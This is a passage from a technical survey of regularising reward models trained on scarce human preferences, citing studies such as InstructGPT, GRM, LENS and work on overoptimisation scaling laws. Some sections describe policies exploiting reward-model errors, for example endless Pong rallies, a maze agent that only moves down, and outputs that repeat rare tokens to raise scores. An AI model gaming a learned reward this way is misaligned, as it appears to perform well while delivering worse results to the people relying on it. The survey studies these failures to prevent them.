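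| Training loss | Validation loss | Ratio | Change to the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.68 | 0.69 | 1.01 | Weaken |
| 0.50 | 0.58 | 1.16 | None |
| 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.40 | None |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 2.00 | Strengthen |

Guessing gives a loss of 0.69, so the model in the first row has learned almost nothing, and weakening its penalty is the right response. The model in the last row predicts new comparisons best of the four, but the rule would strengthen its penalty, which might make its predictions worse.

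The ratio is also noisy when labels are scarce. Suppose the better clip in each pair has a 73% chance of winning and the model predicts exactly that. With 260 validation comparisons, chance typically moves the validation loss by about 5%, which is small compared with the allowed range. A project with 30 labels would have 11 validation comparisons, and chance would typically move the loss by about 23%, enough to push a ratio of 1.3 out of the range in either direction.

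More labels would fix the noise, but some failures don't affect the ratio of validation loss to training loss. The training and validation comparisons come from the same annotators and the same collection of clips, so both losses can be low even if the annotators reward the wrong thing or the clips leave out an important situation.

Christiano and colleagues ran into the second problem when they collected all their labels at the start of training. On Pong, the player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. The reward model had learned only part of what mattered from the early clips, and validation comparisons from those clips would have had the same gap. This is distribution shift, a difference between the cases a model is trained on and those it is used on. The remedy was to keep collecting labels as the player's behaviour changed.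 On Atari, they also trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000 labels, so that new ones carried enough weight.

Later evidence from language models also suggests that validation loss is a poor guide to how well a reward model will work in use. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), the validation losses of reward models with 44 million parameters differed slightly, but the differences did not predict which models would be overoptimised. The model with the highest loss was not overoptimised, while others with lower losses were.

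### A maze and 100 preferences

*Argumentative Reward Learning* (Ward, Belardinelli and Toni, 2022) applied the 2017 method with even fewer labels. The agent had to find its way through a maze, and a person compared videos of random 20-step paths. A reward model fitted to 100 of these preferences predicted 79.8% of test preferences correctly, but it gave high rewards for moving down near the starting point, and the agent trained on it simply moved down. Ward and colleagues attributed this to overfitting.

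With 200 preferences, test accuracy rose to 89.6%, but the agent still finished far from the goal, at 0.90 to 0.94. Agents trained on the true reward reached about 0.65 on the same scale. Ward and colleagues then grouped similar paths. If the person had mostly preferred paths in one group to paths in another, the researchers assumed that every path in the first group was better than every path in the second. This turned the 200 preferences into 4,115 comparisons. Test accuracy hardly changed, at 89.3%, but after ten or fifteen minutes of training the agent finished closer to the goal, at about 0.50.

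Distance to the goal is an imperfect measure in a maze, where the right route may lead away from the goal for a while. The study also used only one maze and fitted one reward model per condition. Grouping gave worse results when the team collected preferences in rounds. The study is therefore weak evidence for the grouping method, but better evidence that two reward models with nearly identical test accuracy can produce very different behaviour.

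### More labels or a larger model

OpenAI's language-model projects had far more labels, but also larger networks. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries, mostly of Reddit posts, for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They started with a language model that could already write summaries, added a linear head and fitted the model to the comparisons.

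To see what limited accuracy, *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* trained seven sizes of reward model, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the number of comparisons raised validation accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model size raised it by about 1.8. Gaining five points from more comparisons alone would take about 23 times as many at that rate, or about 1.5 million instead of 64,000.

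The larger models did better on new comparisons, even though they had many more parameters per label and might have been expected to overfit more. This is probably because they had already learned a great deal about language before training on any labels, so they needed to learn less from the comparisons. But the trend covers only 8,000 labels and up, so it doesn't show that a 13-billion-parameter model is the best choice for someone with 200.

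Stiennon and colleagues trained for a single pass through the data and dropped the 2017 practice of averaging several models. Results depended on the order of the data and the random starting weights of the linear head, so they trained with 3 to 10 random seeds and kept the model that did best on part of the validation set. Selecting a model this way works with thousands of validation comparisons, but with only 100, chance typically moves a measured accuracy of 70% by about 4.6 points. The highest-scoring of ten equally good models may then look several points better than it is.

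Researchers usually bought one label per comparison. Using the majority view of three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but tripled the cost of each comparison. Labels that annotators gave with low confidence were less useful than the others, but including them still improved accuracy.

### Thirty-six comparisons from one ranking

To speed up labelling for InstructGPT, OpenAI had contractors rank between four and nine outputs for each prompt (Ouyang et al., 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). A ranking of K outputs yields K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, so nine outputs yield 36, with each output appearing in eight of them.

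Ouyang and colleagues found that their reward model overfitted in a single pass when they shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset. They attribute this to repeated training on the same outputs. If labellers compare K outputs for a prompt, each output can appear in K − 1 separate updates, so with nine outputs the model can train on the same text eight times in one pass. Their reward models also overfitted when trained for several passes through the data.

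The 36 comparisons contain much less information than 36 independent judgements would, because they all come from one person's ranking of nine outputs. Nine outputs can be ranked in only 362,880 ways, while 36 independent choices between two outputs have about 69 billion possible outcomes. The eight comparisons between neighbours in the ranking imply the other 28. If a tired contractor puts the worst output at the top, that one mistake makes all eight comparisons involving it wrong.

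The fix was to put all the comparisons from a prompt into the same batch, the set of examples behind one update of the network, and average their losses. The network then processes each output once per pass through the data, and all of that output's comparisons affect the same update. For example, the output ranked fifth of nine beats four outputs and loses to four. If all rewards start equal, these eight comparisons cancel out and its reward does not change. In shuffled data, the comparisons arrive at different times, four raising the reward and four lowering it, and the network can reduce the loss each time by memorising details of that text. Averaging also keeps a prompt with nine outputs from counting six times as much as a prompt with four.

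With comparisons grouped by prompt, the model no longer overfitted in one pass, and its validation accuracy and loss improved a lot. Some of the benefit may have come from making fewer updates, which works as a form of early stopping. At 64 prompts per batch, a pass through the 33,000 training prompts takes about 516 updates. If every prompt had nine outputs, a pass using shuffled batches of 64 comparisons would take about 18,600.

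Grouping does not add information. The 33,000 prompts could yield between 198,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, but comparisons from the same ranking are not independent, so the number of independent judgements is much closer to 33,000. If some comparisons from a ranking go into training and others into validation, the model has already been trained on the validation outputs and most of their order. All comparisons from a prompt therefore need to stay in the same set (a later section describes grouped cross-validation, which extends this idea). Ouyang and colleagues split their data by customer, so that no customer's prompts appeared in both sets.

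Even with grouping, training for more than one pass quickly overfitted the reward model and clearly worsened its validation loss. Changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference. A worsening validation loss isn't always a reason to stop training, however. In the same project, the language models that OpenAI trained to imitate human-written answers also started to overfit on validation loss after one pass, but the team trained them for 16 because the extra passes improved both their reward scores and the ratings people gave them.

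### Testing on people who supplied no labels

A reward model can also overfit to its annotators. Ouyang and colleagues checked for this by dividing their contractors into five groups, training on four groups and testing on the fifth, and repeating the process until each group had been left out. The reward models predicted 72.4% of the preferences of contractors in the training groups and 69.6% of those of contractors in the group left out. (An appendix attaches the two figures the other way round, apparently by mistake.)

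The drop of 2.8 points is modest. If the reported margins of 0.4 and 0.9 points are standard errors, the true drop is probably between one and five points. Even 72.4% accuracy probably left room for improvement. Contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, but a model that always predicts the majority choice can match individual contractors more often than they match one another. If the majority were the same size on every comparison, such a model would be about 84% accurate.

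But the test covers only a narrow range of new people. OpenAI had hired about 40 contractors, screened them all in the same way and given them the same instructions. The result suggests that the reward model had not just memorised the tastes of a few individuals, but it doesn't show how well the model would predict the preferences of doctors, teenagers or people who would have failed the screening. The split Jha found between experts and crowdworkers is a reason to expect larger drops for such groups.

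### What developers still do

Grouping by prompt remains the usual practice when annotators compare several outputs, according to Lambert. Many projects no longer need it because they collect only two answers per prompt, which gives one comparison and nothing to group. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes a family of NVIDIA reasoning models, used such pairs to train a 72-billion-parameter reward model. Another option is to treat the whole ranking as one observation. For three outputs ranked A, B, C, the Plackett-Luce model gives the probability

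P(A, B, C) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)) + exp(r(C))) × exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(B)) + exp(r(C))).

The first factor is the chance of choosing A from all three, and the second is the chance of choosing B from the two that remain. With two outputs, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry. The Starling language models used a loss of this kind.

The ridge penalty has become less common in large networks, where Afsharrad and colleagues found it brought no improvement. The settings listed for *Nemotron-Cascade*'s reward model include no penalty tuned to validation loss. Developers who do add a penalty now often apply it to the model's outputs. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) adds a "centering loss" that discourages rewards from drifting away from zero. *RLBFF* (2025) trains some of its reward models to answer yes or no in words and applies a KL penalty to them. A strength of 0.01 worked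 best of the five tested, which ranged from 0.001 to 0.3.

An explicit L2 penalty is still useful when no network shares evidence between answers. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a paper on software agents, fits a separate score to each attempt at a programming task, from only 20 comparisons among a group of eight attempts. Without the penalty, an attempt that won all its comparisons would have an infinite score.

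For small datasets like this one, cross-validation can replace the ratio rule. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) learns the curve that turns reward differences into probabilities, instead of assuming the logistic function. The method overfit when it ran for too many updates, so the experiments used ten-fold cross-validation to choose the number of updates.

The most durable practice is to train for only one pass over the data. *RLBFF* does this for its Bradley-Terry models based on earlier papers, without testing it again, while *Nemotron-Cascade* reports trying longer schedules and getting the best results from one pass. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, the reward models also had their best validation loss and accuracy after one pass, with accuracy of about 65% and 72% on two preference datasets. Training loss fell sharply at the start of each new pass,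 as one would expect if the models remembered particular comparisons. Accuracy was only slightly lower after further passes, so the extra training may mostly harm the models' confidence rather than their rankings.

Training for one pass is still a poor rule for very small datasets. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) trained reward models on feedback from 2,835 examples for 30 to 50 passes and used a development set to pick the best versions. Fifty passes in batches of 24 come to about 5,900 updates, over ten times as many as InstructGPT's reward model received in its single pass. With 200 comparisons in batches of 64, one pass is only four updates, which may be too few to learn much. The developer then has to choose a stopping point some other way, and any labels set aside for that choice leave fewer than 200 for training.

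## Regularising language-model reward models when comparisons are limited

To build a reward model, developers usually replace a pretrained language model's output layer with a randomly initialised linear head, then fine-tune the whole network. With few comparisons, this can damage what the network learned during pretraining, and several methods since 2024 try to limit the damage.

### How a random head distorts pretrained features

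The head's input is called the hidden state. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* that, on each comparison, gradient descent pushes the preferred answer's hidden state in the direction of the head's weights and the rejected answer's hidden state equally far in the opposite direction. Those weights are initially random, so the first updates push the hidden states in an arbitrary direction.

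Kumar and colleagues showed in 2022 why this can make a model less accurate on unfamiliar inputs. A small example illustrates their argument. Suppose a pretrained network computes one useful number, h = x₁ + x₂, where x₁ measures whether an answer's arithmetic is right and x₂ whether its history is right. The true reward equals h. The head multiplies h by a single weight v, which starts at 0.2, and all the training comparisons are about arithmetic.

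If the developers freeze the network and train only the head, v rises to 1, and the model scores history correctly without any history labels. If they fine-tune everything, v and the network's response to x₁ rise together. With small gradient steps, training ends with v at 0.79 and the response to x₁ at 1.26, which multiply to 1, so the arithmetic scores are correct. But the response to x₂ stays the same because no comparison involved history, so a one-unit improvement in history raises the score by 0.79 instead of 1.

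Held-out comparisons about arithmetic would not reveal this error, and training on more arithmetic comparisons would not fix it. Freezing the pretrained feature avoids the error, but only because that feature happens to be exactly right in this example.

### Keeping the text output

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, proposed a compromise called GRM, for "generalizable reward model". It keeps the original text output next to the new reward head, with both reading the same hidden states, and trains them together:

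total loss = (1 − α) × comparison loss + α × generation loss.

The simplest of their three generation losses is −log σ(β × log P(chosen answer | prompt)), where P is the probability that the text output gives to the whole answer and β is 0.1. It penalises changes that make the model worse at writing the preferred answers. The default weight α is only 0.01, but the loss can be large enough to matter even so. An answer of 200 tokens (words or pieces of words), each with a probability of about 0.37, has a log-probability of about −200. Its generation loss is about 20, which adds 0.2 to the total, while a comparison in which the model scores both answers equally adds about 0.69.

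Yang and colleagues trained reward models, using a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, on 40,000 and 400,000 comparisons from Unified-Feedback, a large collection. They tested the reward models on held-out comparisons from the same collection and on two other datasets: HHH-Alignment, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and MT-Bench, which contains human judgements of chatbot answers. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each model ranked correctly.

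| Method | Same source, 40,000 | HHH, 40,000 | MT-Bench, 40,000 | Same source, 400,000 | HHH, 400,000 | MT-Bench, 400,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen network, new head only | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| Label smoothing | 68.5 | 68.8 | 71.9 | 71.5 | 72.1 | 71.2 |
| Average of three models | 69.9 | 72.2 | 71.1 | 72.8 | 76.8 | 73.7 |
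| GRM | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

With 40,000 training comparisons, GRM beat ordinary fine-tuning by 2.7 points on test data from the same source as the training data and by 8.4 points on HHH-Alignment. With 400,000, the gains fell to 1.1 and 6.4 points. On both outside test sets, GRM with 40,000 comparisons beat ordinary fine-tuning with 400,000. HHH-Alignment has only about 220 comparisons, so chance typically moves a score by about three points, but the pattern is what one would expect if fine-tuning mainly harms performance on unfamiliar text.

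The results on RewardBench are harder to interpret. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and 40,000 comparisons, ordinary fine-tuning averaged 68.2 and GRM with a linear head averaged 78.3. Well over half of that gain came from the reasoning questions, where scores ranged from 43.6 to 82.5 across methods and label smoothing alone reached 79.7. Every model also trained for two passes through the data, which may have put the ordinary models at a disadvantage, since earlier developers found that a second pass often causes overfitting.

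Yang and colleagues tested how bad labels affect GRM by corrupting 25% of the labels in a set of 20,000. They used each reward model to select answers or train a model to produce them, then judged the answers with a separate model that stood in for true quality. Most of the alternatives degraded much more than GRM. This is evidence about optimisation, which the next section covers, not about accuracy on held-out comparisons.

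GRM shrinks the hidden states towards those of a language model that could generate the preferred answers. This probably biases them towards features that help to predict text. If annotators cared about something that barely affects the wording, such as whether one digit in a long calculation is right, the generation loss does little to make the network represent it.

In one ablation, performance on the outside sets was worse with α at 0 or 0.1 than with values in between, as expected of a penalty that trades bias against variance. Yang and colleagues derived GRM by imagining an adversary that searches for answers with undeserved high rewards. The same derivation also suggests a simpler penalty, which only raises the rewards of preferred answers and does nothing to preserve text generation. In a second ablation, with 40,000 comparisons, this simpler penalty left HHH-Alignment accuracy at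 70.0 and lowered the RewardBench average from 64.5 to 63.2, while GRM raised them to 78.7 and 69.5. GRM's benefit therefore seems to come from preserving the text features and not from the adversarial argument. Yang and colleagues also report confirming that a random head harms preference learning.

None of this tells us much about 200 comparisons, because their smallest training set had 20,000.

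### Keeping rewards centred

Hong and colleagues looked for the damage in the size of the hidden states. A reward from a linear head can be written as

r = |w| × |h| × cos ψ,

where |w| is the length of the head's weight vector, |h| the length of the hidden state and ψ the angle between them. The comparison loss keeps falling as the gap between two rewards widens, so something on the right-hand side has to grow. In their experiments, |w| started near 1 and stayed there. The distance between the hidden states of preferred and rejected answers grew instead, and it grew unevenly, with a long tail of very large values. Hong and colleagues argue that this uneven growth is the main reason reward models fail on new data. (They call the failure "over-optimization", but they define it as accuracy that rises on familiar data and stalls or falls on new prompts and answers, which is overfitting combined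 with distribution shift.)

Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation, adds one term to the loss:

penalty = λ × (average reward of all answers in the batch)².

Hong and colleagues describe this as a penalty on answers with extreme rewards. In their formula, each answer's correction is proportional to its own reward. But differentiating the penalty as they define it gives a correction proportional to the batch's average reward, so every answer in a batch receives the same correction. A comparison whose two answers score +100 and −100 adds nothing to the penalty.

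What the penalty does limit is how far the midpoint of a comparison, halfway between its two rewards, strays from zero. Take one comparison with rewards of 5 and 3, and another with −3 and −5. In the same batch they average to zero and cost nothing. But batches are random, and a batch with two comparisons like the first has an average of 4 and a penalty of 16λ. Averaged over random batches,

penalty = λ × [(overall average reward)² + (variance of the midpoints) / (comparisons per batch)].

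The penalty is smallest when the two responses in each comparison score +1 and −1, which keeps both gaps at 2. The comparison loss doesn't constrain the midpoints, so they can drift for accidental reasons, and large midpoints need large hidden states. The penalty is therefore a ridge penalty on the midpoints, which the labels don't determine. The "centering loss" in *What do Reward Models Memorize?* has a similar purpose.

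If one prompt received two excellent answers and another received two terrible ones, the penalty pulls both pairs towards the same average score. That does no harm when the model only ranks answers to the same prompt, but it could matter a lot to someone who wants to flag every answer below a fixed score.

To measure robustness, Hong and colleagues trained reward models on 51,200 comparisons of answers from 17 language models, with preferences supplied by an existing reward model, ArmoRM, instead of people. They tested each reward model on familiar and new prompts, with answers from either the same 17 models or four new ones. An ordinary reward model's agreement with ArmoRM, measured by Kendall's τ, was 0.705 on new prompts and 0.587 when the answers also came from new models. Ignoring ties, it ordered about 85% and 79% of pairs the same way as ArmoRM, respectively. New writing styles were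 evidently harder to judge than new prompts. The penalised models agreed best with ArmoRM in all four tests, and their advantage grew with model size.

Hong and colleagues also tried a loss that pushes the rewards for preferred answers above zero and those for rejected answers below it, without limit. This centres the rewards in a sense, but it should increase the spread of the hidden states. It was consistently less accurate than ordinary training, which supports the view that the spread matters. But dividing out the size of the rewards did worse in every test, so size evidently carries some useful information.

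The results are less clear without a stand-in for human preferences. Hong and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 80,000 comparisons and tested it on RM-Bench. The answer with the more polished style is wrong in that benchmark's hard pairs and right in its easy pairs.

| Penalty λ | Hard pairs | Normal pairs | Easy pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8 | 74.0 | 88.4 | 70.1 |
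| 0.0001 | 47.9 | 74.3 | 87.4 | 69.9 |
| 0.001 | 52.1 | 73.5 | 85.0 | 70.2 |
| 0.01 | 55.7 | 72.5 | 81.9 | 70.0 |

A stronger penalty raised accuracy on hard pairs by 7.9 points and lowered it on easy ones by 6.5, leaving the overall score unchanged. The model apparently relied less on style. Hong and colleagues prefer this result because earlier work found that accuracy on hard pairs predicts how well a reward model works in training, while accuracy on easy pairs has almost no predictive value.

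They also measured how many directions the hidden states effectively occupied. The ordinary model's hidden states occupied 23 on its training data and 34 on RM-Bench, while the penalised model's occupied about 33.5 on both. Fine-tuning seems to have confined the ordinary model's representations of the training texts to fewer directions while leaving those of other texts more spread out, much as the arithmetic example would predict. This evidence is suggestive at most, because it compares two models on two quite different datasets.

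### Making new comparisons out of old ones

Tao, Du and Li (2025), in *Limited Preference Data?*, worked with far fewer labels, usually 1,000 comparisons. They leave the language model frozen and create extra training pairs from its hidden states, without writing any new text. Their method, LENS, has four steps:

1. Run every prompt and answer through the language model and save the final hidden state.
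2. Train a variational autoencoder, a small network that compresses each hidden state to a bell curve over 16 numbers and then reconstructs the original. An extra term in the loss pushes the compressed versions of preferred and rejected answers apart.
3. Add random noise to the 16 numbers, keep the most plausible results and expand them back into full-sized hidden states.
4. Treat the variants of a preferred answer as better than the variants of a rejected one, and train a small reward network on the real and synthetic pairs together.

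Nobody judges the synthetic pairs, so their labels are right only if a small change to the 16 numbers produces a small change in true reward. Tao and colleagues prove that, under this kind of smoothness assumption, the gap in true reward between two synthetic answers is at least the original gap minus two error terms. The first grows with the noise times the square root of 16, and the second with the reconstruction error. The synthetic answers therefore keep the original order when the original gap is large, but may reverse it when the gap is small. If the annotator's original choice was wrong, the method copies the mistake into every variant.

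According to a second theorem, the extra pairs reduce error once there are enough real comparisons. The number required grows with the length of the hidden state and depends on an unspecified constant, so the theorem doesn't establish whether 100 comparisons are enough.

In the experiments, each reward model picked the best of 16 answers to a prompt, and a strong existing reward model scored the pick. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, training on 1,000 real comparisons gave a score of 1.43. Expanding that set to two, four and eight times its size raised the score to 1.86, 1.94 and 2.20. On Reddit summaries, the same expansions raised the score from 0.78 to 1.25, 1.44 and 1.48. Using a language model to write new answers and a reward model to label them worked less well, even with full fine-tuning. At eight times the data, that method scored 1.93 on Anthropic's data and 1.23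 on the Reddit summaries.

With 100 real comparisons, a fourfold expansion raised the score from 0.68 to 0.93. That is a useful gain for no extra labelling, but 900 more human comparisons would have raised the score to 1.43. Tao and colleagues found an advantage at every size they tried, up to 50,000 comparisons.

LENS shrinks the reward towards one that changes slowly around each training answer. In linear models with squared error, adding noise of variance s² to every feature has exactly the same average effect as a ridge penalty of strength s². Tao and colleagues tested a similar method, adding noise directly to the hidden states. This gave almost no benefit on the helpfulness and harmlessness data, with scores of 1.46, 1.32 and 1.46. Noise works much better when the autoencoder restricts it to the ways real answers differ.

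The amount of noise also matters. A variance of 0.01 gave the best score, 1.96, compared with 1.63 for 0.001 and 1.51 for 1.0. The noticeable gain at 0.001 is a little odd, because noise that small produces near-copies. Passing the hidden states through a 16-number bottleneck may itself remove accidental detail, which would explain part of the gain.

The bottleneck also introduces bias, because whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct is missing from the synthetic pairs, and rare features are the easiest to lose. If three of the 1,000 comparisons were decided by dangerous instructions, most of the synthetic data could lack what made those answers bad. The term that separates preferred from rejected answers can also exaggerate accidental differences between them. Tao and colleagues found that giving this term too much weight lowered performance, probably because the synthetic pairs became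 too easy.

### When to freeze the base model

Training only a new head is the strictest way to preserve pretrained features, but it performed worst in Yang and colleagues' tests. On the same source, its accuracy was 63.9% with 40,000 comparisons and 63.8% with 400,000. Since ten times as many labels didn't help, the error was due to bias rather than scarce labels. The small Gemma model's hidden states did not contain the information needed to predict preferences, at least not in a form the head could use.

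Fine-tuning's advantage over freezing was much smaller outside the training source. With 40,000 comparisons, fine-tuning led by 4.9 points on the training source but by only 1.7 on HHH-Alignment and 0.9 on MT-Bench. Much of what the fine-tuned model learned was evidently specific to the training source.

With only 1,000 comparisons, there is little reason to fine-tune. Tao and colleagues' frozen model with a small trained network scored 1.43 on the helpfulness and harmlessness data, against 1.49 for full fine-tuning, and 0.78 on summaries, against 0.69. They also tried low-rank adaptation, which fine-tunes a network through small add-on matrices. It adjusts far fewer parameters than full fine-tuning but did worst on both datasets, at 1.28 and 0.57, so one can't predict overfitting just by counting trainable parameters.

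The base model in these tests had 8 billion parameters, four times as many as Yang and colleagues' Gemma, so the two studies differ in more than the number of labels. Together they still suggest, as a default, freezing a large model and training a small, regularised head when there are about a thousand comparisons or fewer. With tens of thousands, they favour fine-tuning with an added term like GRM's generation loss. The number of labels at which to switch is unknown, and will depend on how well the base model already represents what the annotators care about.

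### Is pretraining most of the regularisation?

Arguably, pretraining provides most of the regularisation and the penalties are minor adjustments. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and usually stops early, so it is a form of shrinkage towards the base model. The near-tie at 1,000 comparisons supports this view. So does GRM, which mainly keeps the model closer to its pretrained state and had a larger advantage over ordinary fine-tuning when there were fewer labels.

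Yet the added penalties helped substantially. LENS raised the score of a frozen model by half with the same 1,000 human labels, and GRM's penalty improved the HHH-Alignment score more than ten times the data did for ordinary fine-tuning. Pretraining supplies good features, but the head still has to learn which of thousands of directions to use, and fine-tuning can still distort the features.

A base model is not a neutral target for shrinkage. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the score each model gave to every token in its vocabulary. They then used lists of words that psychologists associate with "agency", such as success and skills, or with "communion",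 such as love and friends.

Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models, which ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing ever. The difference was medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. Two reward models from the same developer were trained on the same preference data, but the Gemma version gave its top scores to variations of "Love" and the Llama version to variations of "Freedom".

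Christian and colleagues found the same split in the language models themselves, before any reward training. They compared two models by treating one as if it were the other after training on some hidden reward:

implied reward = β × log(P₂(answer) / P₁(answer)) + a constant for each prompt,

where P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that the two models give to an answer. They then weighted the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities, so that tokens neither model would ever produce could not dominate. Going from a small Gemma to a small Llama, the token with the highest implied reward was "Freedom". "Love" came second from last out of 85,517, ahead of only a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of different-sized models from the two families, and the gap generally widened as the models got larger.

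To rule out differences in training, Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models with identical settings, varying the source and quantity of the preference data. They found the effect repeatable and called it "surprisingly durable".

The lean towards agency is bias in the statistical sense, because averaging many Llama-based reward models, each trained on different labels, would not remove it. More labels of the usual kind may not help much either. Preference datasets consist mostly of full answers to practical questions, which provide little evidence about whether freedom is better than love. The estimate therefore stays near its starting point, which is zero for ridge and, for a fine-tuned reward model, whatever its base model learned from text.

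One-word answers to grand questions are an unusual test, and nobody can say which of the two leanings is correct. But the same thing could happen with any preference that the labels barely cover, including ones that matter for safety. One check that takes little compute is to fit reward models to the same comparisons on two frozen base models from different families. If the two reward models disagree strongly about some answers, the labels don't determine how to score them, so those answers are good ones to send to annotators next. Agreement is less informative, because base models learn from much the same text and can share a bias.

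## What happens when a policy is optimised against a reward model trained on few labels

Developers use a reward model to improve the policy that selects a system's outputs. Optimisation tests the reward model harder than held-out comparisons do. Held-out comparisons measure its errors on typical outputs, but optimisation moves the policy towards the outputs with the highest scores, which include both good outputs and ones the reward model overrates.

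### Picking the highest score

Suppose a system writes 16 equally good answers, each with a true reward of 0, and the reward model's scores contain independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If a developer picks the top-scoring answer, a method called best-of-n sampling, its score will be 1.77 on average, but its true reward will still be 0. With 1,000 answers, the average top score rises to 3.24 without any gain in true reward.

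When answers differ in quality, selection does some good. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider a learned score that equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed error. If both average zero,

expected true reward = learned score × V / (V + v),

where V is the variance of the true reward and v the variance of the error. If both are 1, the best of 16 answers has an average learned score of 2.50 and a true reward of 1.25. Suppose four times as many labels would cut v to 0.25. The learned score would then fall to 1.97 and the true reward would rise to 1.58. Scarce labels therefore make the chosen answers worse while making them look better.

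In this simple model, more selection never lowers the true reward. The true reward falls only if something else goes wrong, such as larger errors on unusual outputs. Suppose 99% of answers are ordinary, with V and v both 0.5, so half of any learned score reflects true reward. The other 1% are odd in a way the labels never covered. Lambert's example is a model that repeats rare tokens because they happen to raise the score. The odd answers all have a true reward of −2, and the errors in their learned scores have a standard deviation of 3.

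| Learned score | Share of answers with this score that are odd | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.49 |
| 2 | 1% | 0.97 |
| 3 | 7% | 1.25 |
| 4 | 58% | −0.30 |
| 5 | 98% | −1.93 |

Optimisation helps here when it is mild but does serious damage when it is strong. A held-out test of 200 comparisons would contain about four odd answers, too few to reveal the problem.

### Low error without low regret

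Regret is how much less true reward a policy earns by following the learned reward than the best available policy would earn. Low error, whether on the training data or on new cases, does not guarantee low regret, as Zhu and colleagues' four-option problem showed.

A reward model can have a small average error on outputs like those in its training data and still greatly overrate the outputs a policy learns to produce. Let ε be that average absolute error. A group of outputs that makes up a share q of the data can have an average error as large as ε/q. If ε is 0.01 and q is 0.001, the reward model can overrate each output in the group by 10 points. If a policy then learns to produce only those outputs, the reward model's average error on the policy's outputs is 10.

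Limiting how strongly a policy is optimised limits the harm from the reward model's errors. Best-of-n sampling can make any output at most n times as likely as before, so if the average error was ε before selection, it is at most nε on the chosen outputs. The same limit applies to the outputs that a perfect judge would choose from the same n. The regret relative to that judge is therefore at most 2nε, because the chosen output may be overrated and the best one underrated. With ε = 0.01, this bound is 0.32 for n = 16, but 200 for n = 10,000, which is too large to be useful.

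### A large reward model in place of people

Measuring true quality throughout training would take an enormous number of human labels, so Gao and colleagues instead treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the truth. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers by marking the one with the higher score as preferred, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these labels. They optimised policies against the smaller models, by best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and tracked the scores from both the smaller model and the 6-billion-parameter one.

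The learned reward kept rising, while the true reward rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues measured how far a policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the initial policy. For best-of-n sampling the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, or 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. The true reward, measured from its starting level, followed

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

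R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The coefficient α sets the initial gain and β sets how quickly the damage builds up. For best-of-n sampling, the peak comes at d = α/(2β) and has height α²/(4β), so halving β doubles both the safe distance and the best achievable reward. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve from experiments with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, then tested it successfully with up to 60,000. The reinforcement-learning curve can't be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

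More comparisons raised the true reward and narrowed the gap between the two rewards, though α and β varied less regularly with the number of labels than with model size. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance, and optimising against them achieved little. Training for four passes through the same data instead of one made no difference to the true reward, but four times as many comparisons helped a lot, so the models needed more comparisons rather than more training steps.

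The figure of 2,000 applies only to that experiment and is not a general minimum. Tao and colleagues' small reward network, for example, improved substantially between 100 and 1,000 comparisons. Gao and colleagues were surprised that larger reward models did not pass the threshold with far fewer comparisons, and noted that other internal results contradicted this finding.

Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, and used GPT-4's judgements as a proxy for true quality when evaluating them. The curve used for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning fitted these results too, with about half the error of a quadratic curve.

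### How far a given number of labels can take a policy

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much optimisation M comparisons can support. They assume that the true rewards of possible outputs are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and that a share p of all outputs is relevant to any one prompt. For a policy whose KL divergence from its starting point is at most K, they prove that

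gain in true reward ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The second limit comes from the number of outputs that the labels cover. M comparisons involve at most 2M outputs, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt, and the labels carry no information about any other output. The best of N draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ exceeds the average by at most σ√(2 log N).

The practical advice is to let K grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For best-of-n sampling, K is close to log n − 1, so the number of candidate answers can grow roughly in proportion to the number of labels. Neither p nor the right constant is known in practice, so a developer can use this rule to adjust a working setup but not to choose the initial settings.

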